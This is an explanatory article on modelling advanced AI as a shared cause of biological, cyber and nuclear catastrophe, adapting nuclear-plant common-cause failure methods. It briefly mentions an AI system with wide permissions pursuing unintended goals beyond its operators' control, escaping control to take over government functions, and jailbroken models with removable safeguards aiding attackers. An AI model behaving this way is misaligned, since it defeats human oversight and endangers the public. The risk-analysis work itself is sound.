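# Modelling advanced AI as a common cause of biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophe

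## What it means for AI to be a common cause of separate catastrophes

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk estimate how likely events such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic are to kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. They usually present the results in a table with one row per hazard. Advanced AI often has its own row, but it could also contribute to the other hazards. For example, it could help someone build a pathogen, break into a power grid or mislead a government in a nuclear crisis. In a common-cause model, AI is a single condition that raises the probability of several catastrophes, even if none of them causes another.

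The practical problem is whether the estimates for these risks can be added together. For example, a minister might want a single figure from a table with separate rows for AI, pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear war.

Existing lists of catastrophic risks make it hard to treat AI as a common cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The research organisation RAND (2024) assigned a team to each of six hazards, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics, and another team to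 crosscutting themes. Neither list has a separate entry for cyber risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the code's four headings as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But these are all risks from AI, whereas Ord and RAND list AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen could go under either AI or pandemics, and could be counted twice by mistake.

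Cleaning up the headings solves only part of the problem, because the rows may still rise and fall together.

### The probability terms, with two people late for work

Anna and Ben work in the same shop and travel by different routes. It snows on one working day in ten. Each of them has a 60% chance of being late on a snowy day and a 10% chance on any other day.

The *marginal probability* that Anna is late, whatever happens to Ben, is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 15%. Ben's is the same. The *joint probability* that both are late on the same day is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 4.5%. The *conditional probability* that Ben is late given that Anna is late is the joint probability divided by Anna's marginal probability, 4.5 / 15, or 30%.

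Two events are *independent* if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability is then the product of their individual probabilities. Here the product is 2.25%, half the true probability that both people are late. Learning that Anna is late doubles the probability that Ben is late, so the two events have a positive *correlation*, which means they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. This is true even though neither person delays the other. Once the shopkeeper knows whether it snowed, learning that Anna is late no longer changes the probability that Ben is late. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. In a common-cause model of catastrophe, the snow is replaced by the *AI state*, a variable with values such as "hazardous" or "contained" over a decade.

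Ord used the same arithmetic when an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether a warmer world would be more vulnerable to pandemics. He said that some people worry particularly about such "double catastrophes". But if two events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, so arguments that need both to happen are hard to sustain unless something correlates them. He doubted that the link between climate change and pandemics was strong enough.

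AI is a more promising candidate. In an extreme case, the hazardous AI state has a probability of 1 in 10 and neither catastrophe can happen outside it. Each catastrophe must then have a 1 in 10 chance inside that state to keep its overall probability at 1 in 100, and the joint probability is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the figure from multiplying the two overall probabilities, but still only a tenth of the probability of either catastrophe, so a weaker form of Ord's scepticism holds.

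### Four roles for AI

People who say that "AI increases catastrophic risk" may mean any of four things.

AI can itself be the hazard, as when a system with wide permissions pursues an objective its operators never intended and nobody manages to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this AI-driven risk and points out that it requires neither consciousness nor hostility. The paper contrasts it with AI-enabled risk, where a person supplies the harmful aim and the system carries it out.

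AI can be a *risk factor* for one catastrophe, meaning that it raises the probability of that catastrophe without being one itself. An AI adviser that helps a small group through the difficult parts of making a biological weapon raises the probability of a pandemic and leaves the probabilities of the other catastrophes unchanged. The size of the increase depends on *uplift*, the extra ability the group gains compared with working without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a better score on an information task does not establish success in a laboratory.

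AI can be a common cause of several catastrophes, even when the people responsible have no connection to each other. If a developer releases a model whose safeguards users can remove, one group could use it to work on a pathogen while another, unaware of the first, uses it to attack a power grid. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, published by ALLFED, a charity that plans for food supply after disasters, names AI as a factor in nuclear tension, bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure all at once. Separate catastrophes could also share a cause because frontier models cost so much to build that few organisations can make them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models with the same weaknesses. This argument is about correlated faults in general, and separate evidence is needed to establish whether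 they extend to biological and nuclear risks.

Finally, AI can be a link in a *cascade*, where one event causes another. For example, hackers could feed false data to an AI system that a military uses for early warning. If the system then reported incoming missiles, officers with minutes to decide might believe it, and the cyberattack would have caused a nuclear crisis through the AI system. The 2026 review article *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* includes adversarial manipulation and automation errors among the dangers of putting AI into nuclear command and early warning.

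One model can fill more than one of these roles. If a jailbroken system makes it easier both to create pathogens and to break into computer systems, it is a common cause. If one of those intrusions then sets off a nuclear crisis, there is also a cascade. An analyst modelling AI as a common cause has to say which part of the danger comes from the common cause and which part comes from cascades.

### Why the difference between a cascade and a common cause matters

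In a second version of the shop example, it never snows, but Ben sometimes gets a lift from Anna. Anna is late 15% of the time. Ben is late 30% of the time when she is late and a little over 12% of the time when she is punctual. Ben is therefore late 15% of the time overall, and both are late 4.5% of the time. These are the same figures as in the snowy town, so nobody could tell from the attendance book alone which town the shop was in.

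The two towns need different remedies, though. In the snowy town, clearing the roads well enough to make snowy days like any other would cut each person's chance of being late to 10% and the joint probability to 1%. Buying Ben a bus pass would achieve nothing there, since he never rode with Anna. In the other town, clearing the roads would be a waste of money, but a bus pass would break the link between Ben's lateness and Anna's. It would cut his chance of being late to about 12% and the joint probability to about 1.9%, without changing how often Anna is late.

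How to reduce the risk of correlated catastrophes depends on why they are correlated. If cyber disaster and nuclear war are correlated because cyberattacks start nuclear crises, the solution is to cut that link, for instance by keeping warning systems off exposed networks or giving leaders more time to check an alarm. If they are correlated because hackers and a reckless military both use the same badly secured model, those measures leave the shared source in place. Only a measure that acts on AI itself (an *upstream measure*) lowers both risks.

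There have been too few catastrophes to estimate a correlation between them, let alone distinguish its possible causes, so the analyst has to argue from the mechanisms that could link them. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about infrastructure, distinguish a common weakness that causes several services to fail from disruption that spreads between them, and add that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade".

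Catastrophes can also coincide by chance. ALLFED gives an earthquake that triggers a tsunami as an example of a simple cascade, then cites the locust swarms that hit parts of Africa and Asia during COVID-19. The pandemic did not cause the swarms, but lockdowns kept workers from moving, and the two together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone. Events can be independent in probability and still compound each other's damage, which is another effect that a correlation figure doesn't measure.

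### Where the idea comes from

Ord defined a risk factor's contribution as the amount by which total existential risk over the century would fall if the factor were removed. He acknowledged that some intuitive version of the idea had been around for a long time. He guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth. On his overall estimate of 1 in 6, that is 1 in 60, well above his figure for asteroids. A factor that could never end humanity by itself may therefore deserve more attention than a hazard capable of doing so.

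The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not sum to the total risk. If great-power war had already been eliminated, removing another factor that raises risk partly by causing such wars would reduce the risk by less than if that factor had been removed first.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed out that the importance of a risk factor depends on the size of the risks it affects. On Ord's numbers, an AI effect that doubled the risk from engineered pandemics would add more than three percentage points, while one that doubled the risk from nuclear war would add a tenth of a percentage point. Ord also called the concept of a risk factor dangerous, because it lets people relabel whatever they already wanted to work on as a way of reducing existential risk. AI is especially open to this misuse because it affects nearly everything. The claim that it "affects all risks"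 is easy to make and should count for little until somebody specifies how AI affects a risk and by how much.

Ord's leading example of a risk factor was war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) treats AI as one too, and deliberately avoids assuming human-level systems. Its diagram connects AI to existential risks through the things AI disturbs, including relations between states, cybersecurity and the flow of information. Several of these intermediate points feed more than one risk. An AI arms race, for example, worsens tension between states, which leads both to nuclear weapons and to state bioweapons programmes. This is a common-cause structure, though the paper doesn't call it one. The diagram has gaps for modelling the three catastrophes together, because it includes cyber conflict only as a route to other disasters and its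 arrows carry no numbers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose to say little about AI's benefits, which matters because AI that improves vaccines or network defence could lower several risks together, just as misuse raises them.

Later work looks more closely at what happens after the harm begins. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller AI-driven disruptions that weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a collapse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI harms make one another worse by using up society's capacity to respond, and compares this to how COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Both accounts suggest that AI could be a common cause in two ways, by making attacks more likely and by weakening the defences against all of them. Neither estimates how probable this is. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose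 October 2026 paper distinguishes propagation from shared causes most clearly, do not estimate it either, and they state that they give no probability of extinction.

### Has anyone built the full model?

Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative model in which AI is the common cause of biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophe. Existing papers treat parts of the problem separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers only cyber risk. It breaks attacks into steps and assigns probabilities using Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables and the probabilistic links between them). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces several kinds of catastrophe and analyses each independently, though it notes that real risks interconnect. *Dark Speculation* (2025) lists infrastructure, energy, biological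 and military disasters as separate categories and describes the distribution of losses in each as unknown.

Studies that connect different risks tend to examine other combinations. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024) projects 19 indicators of growth or decline to 2075 across AI, climate, synthetic biology and financial markets, but it models how economic shocks cascade rather than a common cause. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* has the structure of a common-cause model, with one factor acting on several existential risks, but that factor is war. The closest match in method may be *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether AI safety techniques would all fail together. It applies shared-failure reasoning to the safeguards rather than the catastrophes.

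### What the model is for, and the order of work

A common-cause model should answer three questions. The first is how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes happens. Sienicki and Sienicki show that *expected losses* can be added across risks whether or not the risks are independent, provided nothing is counted twice, but the probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how the risks vary together. The second question is how often two or more catastrophes would strike in the same period, when hospitals, armies and governments have the least spare capacity. The third, which matters for setting priorities, is how much a measure on AI itself achieves compared with a *downstream measure*, which acts on a single risk whatever its cause, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

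Building the model takes seven steps. Much of the method comes from nuclear engineers, who have long dealt with single faults that can disable several backup systems at once.

1. Define the catastrophes and the period, so that each possible disaster falls under one heading.
2. Trace the channels from AI to each catastrophe, and mark separately any channel that runs from one catastrophe to another.
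3. Estimate the probability of each catastrophe in each AI state, counting AI's help to defenders as well as to attackers.
4. Choose a model of dependence. The simplest assumes that the catastrophes are independent once the AI state is known.
5. Put numbers on the dependence, then vary them to find out which ones drive the answer.
6. Check whether the safeguards against the different catastrophes would fail together.
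7. Compare upstream and downstream measures by how far each lowers the total and the joint probabilities.

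## How nuclear risk analysts treat failures that share a cause

After a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, so operators have to go on cooling it. Designers therefore install backup pumps and generators that take over if others fail. But a backup pump doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the first, for instance because one technician reassembled both wrongly. Nuclear engineers have spent fifty years estimating how much protection backups give, using *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which breaks an accident into smaller events, gives each a probability and combines them by logic.

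### Fault trees and event trees

A PRA uses two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as the plant losing its connection to the grid, and branches on whether each safety system works, such as whether the diesel generators start and then whether the pumps run. Each path ends with a safe plant or a damaged core, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it.

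The probability at each branch comes from a *fault tree*, which starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. A cooling system with two pumps, each able to do the whole job, fails if pump A fails AND pump B fails. Pump A fails if its motor burns out OR its valve sticks OR somebody forgets to reconnect it after maintenance.

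According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, the first full-scope use of these techniques was its own *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the historian Wellock, recounts that the engineering professor Norman Rasmussen proposed combining fault trees, which already existed, with more powerful computers and a growing record of how components performed. In conventional safety analysis, engineers specified enough redundancy to guarantee a minimum of protection and did not consider the total failure of the safety systems any further. Rasmussen's team treated all failures as possible and gave them probabilities, so they had to ask how often all the backups would fail together. The study has an appendix on "common mode failures", an older name for failures that share a cause.

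Critics vigorously attacked the study's executive summary, which presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the work could support. In a later history, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the NRC acknowledged that limited data had made the calculations uncertain. Rasmussen's team at least had operating records for pumps and valves, whereas anyone who builds a similar tree for AI, pandemics and nuclear war will have much less data.

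### What counts as a common-cause failure

The NRC's 1998 guidelines on the subject, NUREG/CR-5485, set four criteria for a *common-cause failure*:

1. Two or more components fail, or are in a state that would have made them fail if the plant had needed them.
2. They fail close enough together in time to put the safety job they share in doubt.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism.
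4. Each failure lies within the boundary that the analyst has drawn around the component.

The last criterion prevents a common mistake. Suppose a diesel generator stops because the fuel storage tank is empty. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) point out in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that the analyst should either count the tank as part of the generator or record the failure against the tank. Recording the failure against the generator while leaving the tank outside its boundary hides the cause.

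The third criterion separates a root cause from a *coupling factor*, which is whatever the components share that lets one cause affect them all. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from NRC guidance in which a pump fails because a steam leak filled the room with humid air and maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet. A second pump would fail as well only if something linked it to the first, such as being in the same room or having its cabinet left open by the same crew. Repairing the steam pipe removes the cause, but moving the second pump to another room removes the coupling, which also protects against fires and floods that nobody has thought about yet.

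In the earlier example of a model with removable safeguards, the cause is the weak safeguards, and the coupling factor is that unconnected groups can obtain the same model.

Next, the analyst must decide which components a single cause could affect. The NRC's handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), calls such a set a *common cause component group*. The industry standard lists service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance as factors to consider. The handbook states that no guidance explains how to weigh these factors, so modellers rely on experience. In practice, a group usually consists of redundant components within one system that have the same failure data. Modellers normally leave a spare diesel generator of a different design out of the main generators' group, even though the same crew may service all of them. The handbook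 acknowledges that this understates the risk.

Equipment of different designs can still share a weakness. In 1998 the packing, which seals the shaft, failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant. The two types have different power sources so that a single fault will not stop both. Modellers sometimes make the opposite mistake and overcount shared failures. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* describes a site with five diesel generators and seven overlapping groups in its risk model, and warns that such overlaps can count one failure twice.

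### The beta factor, worked by hand

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a 0.01 chance of failing when needed, and loses cooling only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing cooling is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

The *beta factor* is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that fail the whole group. With a beta factor of 0.1, each pump's 0.01 splits into 0.001 from shared causes and 0.009 from causes of its own. In the fault tree, the analyst replaces "pump A fails" with an OR gate: pump A fails by itself, or the shared event happens. The same shared event also appears under pump B. Cooling then fails if the shared event happens or if both pumps fail separately. Leaving aside a negligible overlap, the probability is

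0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

about eleven times the figure under independence. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the shared causes.

With the beta factor, adding a third identical pump reduces the probability that all the pumps fail by only around 7%, to 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.001. If the failures were independent, the third pump would cut that probability a hundredfold, to one in a million.

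With the beta factor included, the probability that pump B has failed once pump A has failed is 0.00108 / 0.01, or about 11%, compared with 1% under independence. Pump B will therefore usually pass a test even when the cause of the first failure could have spread to it. Plant operators often argue that a successful test shows the two pumps had nothing in common, but the NRC handbook rejects that argument when its analysts judge how serious the first failure was. Similarly, when an AI incident affects only one kind of risk, its cause might still be able to affect the others.

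The beta factor model suits cases where data are scarce because it has only one number to estimate. But it assumes that either one component fails alone or the whole group fails. Real groups often fail in part, as when two of three pumps stop.

### Alpha factors, and the attempt to split them by cause

The NRC's plant models use *alpha factors*, which come directly from counts of past failures. For a group of m components, let nₖ be the number of recorded failure events in which exactly k of them failed. Then

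αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Each alpha factor is therefore the fraction of failure events that disabled exactly k components. If Qₜ is the total failure probability of one component, the probability of a shared event that disables a particular set of k components is

Qₖ = αₖ Qₜ / C(m−1, k−1).

Here C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k−1 failed components from the remaining m−1. Dividing by it spreads the probability evenly over the possible sets.

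Take three pumps with Qₜ = 0.01 and an invented record of 100 failure events. In 95 of them one pump failed, in three of them two failed, and in two of them all three failed. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. A given pump fails alone with probability 0.0095, a given pair fails together with probability 0.03 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.00015, and all three fail together with probability 0.0002. The plant loses all its pumps if they fail separately, if one fails alone while the other two fail as a pair (which can happen in three ways), or if one event takes out all three:

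0.0095³ + 3 × 0.0095 × 0.00015 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.0002.

Assuming the failures are independent would give a probability of 0.000001, about 200 times too low. The two triple failures in the record account for nearly all of the difference, so misclassifying a single event would change the estimate a great deal.

The estimate also depends on what analysts assume about testing. The formula above applies when a plant tests its pumps at different times. For plants that test them all together, *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) gives a version that weights each alpha factor by the number of components that failed. With the same 100 events, this version gives a probability of about 0.0006, nearly three times as high.

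Ordinary alpha factors mix all causes together. The nuclear industry has complained that, as a result, the assessment of a pump failure caused by weather includes the chance of a design error. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh developed a version that takes account of causes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report estimates for five groups of causes: faults inside the component, design, environment, human action and "other".

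For each cause i, they divide the number of events in which k components failed by the total number of failure events from that cause:

αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nₜ,ᵢ.

They then weight each result by γᵢ, the share of all failure events due to cause i. The weighted sum γ₁αₖ,₁ + γ₂αₖ,₂ + … equals the ordinary αₖ.

The alpha factor varies with the cause of failure. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it is 0.0107 overall for two pumps failing together, 0.0152 for design errors, 0.0194 for human action and 0.0347 for environmental causes. In the estimates that pool all types of component, the figure for environmental causes is two to three times the general one, and the figure for faults inside the component is about half of it. A worn bearing usually affects only one pump, but debris in the cooling water reaches every pump that draws on it.

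Few analysts are ready to rely on these numbers. Wishart and colleagues, who work for the Electric Power Research Institute and the manufacturer Westinghouse, note that the database allows only one cause per event, although most failures have several. In one case, the entry for a common-cause failure lists a manufacturing error as the cause, while the record for one of the components involved lists wear. About a quarter of the estimates have an error factor above 20, which means roughly that the high-end estimate is more than 20 times the middle one, and 5% have an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined, and the NRC handbook generally recommends against using causal alpha factors in assessments.

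The handbook raises another objection, which matters more for AI. Alpha factors measure how often past failures were shared, not how likely a failure is when a particular cause is present. A design flaw that could disable every pump might look weakly coupled in the data because it has rarely occurred. Anyone modelling AI needs the probability of each catastrophe if AI is in a hazardous state, and past failures contain very little information about that.

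### Modelling a known cause explicitly

When analysts know what the components share, they can include it in the fault tree. The NRC handbook gives the example of several relief valves that run off one power supply. A modeller could use the valves' alpha factors to account for the chance of losing the supply, but an analyst who wants to assess a fault in the supply itself should, according to the handbook, add that fault as a separate event.

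Suppose that half of the 0.001 from shared causes in the two-pump example comes from a power supply that both pumps use. The analyst gives the supply its own event, with probability 0.0005, and reduces the shared remainder to 0.0005 to avoid counting the supply twice. The total is still 0.00108, but the analyst can now calculate that a reliable second supply would cut it to about 0.00058, which was not possible with the beta factor alone. The beta factor then covers only the shared causes that analysts have not identified or have chosen not to model separately.

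In recent work, nuclear risk analysts favour explicit modelling of the causes that most resemble AI. Ma and colleagues (2026) consider digital control systems, where one failure can affect many components in different systems with different functions. They conclude that analysts should model those connections explicitly instead of extending parameters to cover them. Wishart and colleagues argue the same for extreme environmental stress, which caused 21 recorded common-cause failures from 2006 to 2020. The alpha factor for losing two components out of two to such stress is 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that these failures are not random. If debris enters the water intake and blocks equipment, analysts should model the blockage as a consequence of the debris, as they already do for the consequences of an earthquake.

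### Seismic PRA, step by step

An earthquake shakes every part of a plant at once, including parts with different designs, makers and maintenance crews. Analysts handle this in four steps.

Analysts begin with a *hazard curve* for the site, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level. They usually measure shaking by peak ground acceleration, expressed as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. A curve might show at least moderate shaking 11 times in 1,000 years and severe shaking once. Subtracting gives 10 episodes per 1,000 years that are moderate but not severe.

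Each component then gets a *fragility curve*, the probability that it fails at each level of shaking. A common formula is

P(failure at shaking a) = Φ( ln(a / A) / s ),

where A is the acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing, s describes how gradually the curve rises, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the result into a probability. A pump with A = 0.6g and s = 0.4 has a 4% chance of failing at 0.3g, 50% at 0.6g and 84% at 0.9g. A plant has a very large number of components, so analysts economise. In typical studies, the NRC explains, they use a simpler method with generic values for the spread, and save the detailed calculation for the components that contribute most to the risk.

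The third step is to run the plant's event trees and fault trees at each level of shaking, with the failure probabilities for that level. Finally, the analysts multiply each result by the frequency of that level and add up. For a continuous hazard curve H(a), the sum becomes an integral:

yearly failure frequency = ∫ P(failure at a) × (−dH/da) da.

The term −dH/da is the frequency of shaking at level a itself, as opposed to shaking above it.

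To illustrate the method, suppose a plant has one pump and one water tank. Neither fails in weak shaking, and at any given level of shaking their failures are independent.

| Shaking | Probability per year | Pump fails | Tank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Severe | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Across all levels of shaking, the pump fails with a yearly probability of 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.0013, and the tank with a yearly probability of 0.0005. Multiplying those two figures, as if the failures were independent, gives 0.00000065 for losing both. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.0005 + 0.001 × 0.32, or 0.000325, which is 500 times higher and comes almost entirely from severe shaking.

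The dependence between the pump and the tank comes entirely from the ground they share, so analysts don't have to choose a beta factor. The calculation works even though the two have nothing else in common. It does assume that, within each row, they fail independently. Analysts often drop that assumption for identical components standing side by side, because these tend to shake in the same way and so fail together.

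### AI capability in the place of shaking

The shop example was a small seismic PRA with snow in place of shaking. For AI, the hazard curve becomes a set of probabilities for different AI states, defined, for example, by how capable the most widely available systems become over a decade and how well anybody controls them. Each catastrophe has its own fragility curve, which gives its probability in each state.

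A beta factor is hard to apply to catastrophic risks, because the standard parametric models need components that are alike. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that every component in a group must have the same model and the same data. Catastrophic risks differ much more than this allows. Ord's figures were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. With a beta factor of 0.1 for pandemics, a tenth of their probability, or 1 in 300, would come from causes that bring about every catastrophe in the group. Nuclear war would then have a probability of at least 1 in 300, more than three times Ord's figure. Fragility curves avoid this contradiction, because the curve for pandemics can rise steeply with AI capability while the curve for nuclear war stays almost flat.

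The seismic layout also separates the effects of upstream and downstream measures. Securing models against theft makes dangerous AI states less likely, which changes the hazard curve. Screening DNA orders lowers only the biological fragility curve. With a beta factor, an analyst would have to represent both measures by adjusting the same few numbers, and would struggle to identify the effect of each.

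The analogy has some serious weaknesses. Shaking has a natural scale, but AI capability may not, because a system could be very good at finding software flaws and of little use in a laboratory. Earthquake engineers face a milder version of this problem. Some prefer to measure shaking at the frequency that matters to a particular component, because a single peak value can mislead. AI capability may likewise need separate measures for separate skills.

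A fragility curve for AI could fall over part of its range, because more capable AI can help defenders, whereas stronger shaking never makes a pump less likely to fail. The risk from AI also depends on how people react to it, unlike the strength of an earthquake. A government that expects dangerous systems may restrict them, and an attacker who finds one route closed may try another.

Timing is another problem, because a hazardous AI state could last for years. An earthquake lasts about a minute, and the NRC's plant models typically estimate whether safety equipment will work for the following 24 hours. Two catastrophes could both result from the same AI state but happen eight years apart, which would not meet the second criterion for a common-cause failure. A joint probability for a decade doesn't specify how close together the events would be, so the analyst has to state that separately.

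### The limits of the nuclear record

Alpha and beta factors depend on decades of failure records for similar equipment, and even the nuclear industry is running short of new data. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause failures at American plants from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Failures that disabled an entire group fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for safety, but the researchers expect estimates to become harder to make and suggest that a new method may be necessary.

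Records are even scarcer for failures that span different parts of a site. NRC staff and the Idaho National Laboratory looked for similar components that failed at about the same time at two reactors on the same site. The NRC paper reports 10 such cases among 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021. As a stopgap, it recommends multiplying the usual parameters by 0.1 when extending them across reactors. Six of the ten cases involved the strainers that filter incoming water. The coupling between reactors therefore seems weak in general but stronger where both depend on the same surroundings.

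The NRC's standard models leave out failures that share a cause across different systems within one reactor. The NRC paper calls this omission "nonconservative", meaning that it tends to understate the risk, and gives two reasons for it. The database records events by reactor and component, so analysts can only infer a connection by comparing reports. Groups that spanned several systems would also be too large and complex for the existing formulas. Earthquakes are a partial exception because seismic PRA explicitly models how shaking affects every system, so the gap is limited to causes that have not been modelled in this way.

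The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Collection and Analysis of Intersystem Common-Cause Failure Events* (2022) found 25 common-cause failures that affected more than one system, about 1.4% of all the common-cause failures in an international database. In some cases, work on one system disabled another. In others, systems that looked different contained the same type of circuit breaker. The agency converts its count into a beta factor of about 0.02 between systems. Using that figure for AI would be a mistake, because it is a share of failures already known to have a common cause and it describes machinery built to nuclear standards. It doesn't show whether a model that helps somebody make a pathogen also makes a nuclear crisis more likely.

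Nuclear researchers have proposed a *general dependency model* for components that are not alike. It is a Bayesian network that represents causes, coupling factors and defences directly. In a 2021 study, Ma and colleagues compared it with a modified alpha-factor model for the NRC's use, judging both by the available data, the software required and how easily analysts could apply them. They chose the alpha-factor model, which is reasonable for a regulator with decades of pump records.

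Biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophes are different systems in this sense, and they have no comparable records. An analyst therefore cannot look up an alpha factor for them and has to model AI's effect on each one explicitly. The model will still miss some shared causes. Assuming that the catastrophes are otherwise independent would repeat the omission that the NRC calls nonconservative, so the analyst also has to include an allowance for the remaining dependence and judge how large it should be.

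## Defining the events so that no catastrophe is counted twice

Nuclear analysts define a boundary around each component so that they record a failure only once, and catastrophes need boundaries for the same reason. If an analyst lists a pandemic from an AI-designed virus under both pandemics and AI, adding up the lists counts it twice.

### A ledger of 1,000 decades

Suppose an analyst could look at 1,000 equally likely versions of the next decade and record every catastrophe in each. The numbers here are invented.

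| Catastrophe | Decades in which it happens | Of these, decades in which it needed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 | 10 |
| Cyber | 40 | 20 |
| Nuclear | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 76 | 36 |

A colleague then notices that AI has no row of its own and adds one, "AI: 36". The total rises from 76 to 112, about 47% above the true figure, although nothing has changed in any of the 1,000 decades.

AI belongs in the right-hand column because it is a cause of events that already have rows. It needs its own row only for catastrophes that fit nowhere else, such as a system escaping its operators' control and taking over the functions of government without using a pathogen, a warhead or a cyberattack. If that happened four times in the 1,000 decades, an extra row labelled "other AI catastrophes" would show 4, and the total would be 80.

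The total is the number of events, so it can be higher than the number of decades with a catastrophe. A pandemic and a nuclear war in the same decade count as two events. With 76 events, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is therefore at most 7.6%, and it is lower the more often catastrophes occur in the same decade.

### Fixing the threshold, the period and the row

An analyst first has to decide how much harm makes a catastrophe, and published thresholds differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a 2025 exercise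 by the security organisation in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. That would count as a catastrophe under the threshold quoted in Axios, but the death toll is less than a tenth of what the tournament's definition requires.

The choice of threshold greatly changes the probability. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's skilled generalist forecasters gave a median of 4% for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. In a separate survey, their median for an engineered pathogen killing at least 10% was 0.8%. The sum of a pandemic estimate that uses the first threshold and a nuclear estimate that uses the second would be meaningless.

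Cyber disasters can do huge damage while killing few people, so a threshold in deaths alone would exclude most of them. But a threshold in deaths or dollars may include cyber events much milder than the biological ones. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, 1 million deaths would equal more than $8 trillion, so a cyberattack could meet the threshold in Axios with about an eightieth of the harm that a pandemic would need. To compare the rows, an analyst should convert deaths and damage to one scale or report the cyber row separately.

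An event's probability also depends on the length of the period. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year without AI's help, and at 1.0% a year under one assumption about how much AI helps. If every year carries the same independent chance, those figures become about 1.5% and 9.6% over a decade. The analyst also needs a rule for events that span two periods, such as assigning each one to the decade in which it begins.

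Each event then goes in one row, according to whether a pathogen, the disruption of computer systems, or nuclear weapons did the harm. If hackers feed false data to a warning system and start a nuclear war, the ledger should list one nuclear event with a cyber cause, and a separate cyber event only if the cyberattack did enough damage by itself to pass the threshold. A famine that follows the war counts as part of the nuclear event.

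The row for other AI catastrophes needs its own threshold. One candidate is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its long-term future. They point out that this could happen gradually and that people might remain alive and even prosperous, so a threshold based on deaths could miss it. They also distinguish such outcomes from the mechanisms that lead to them, and warn that the outcomes can overlap. An analyst therefore shouldn't add up separate rows for extinction, the collapse of civilisation and disempowerment, because this could count the same catastrophe more than once.

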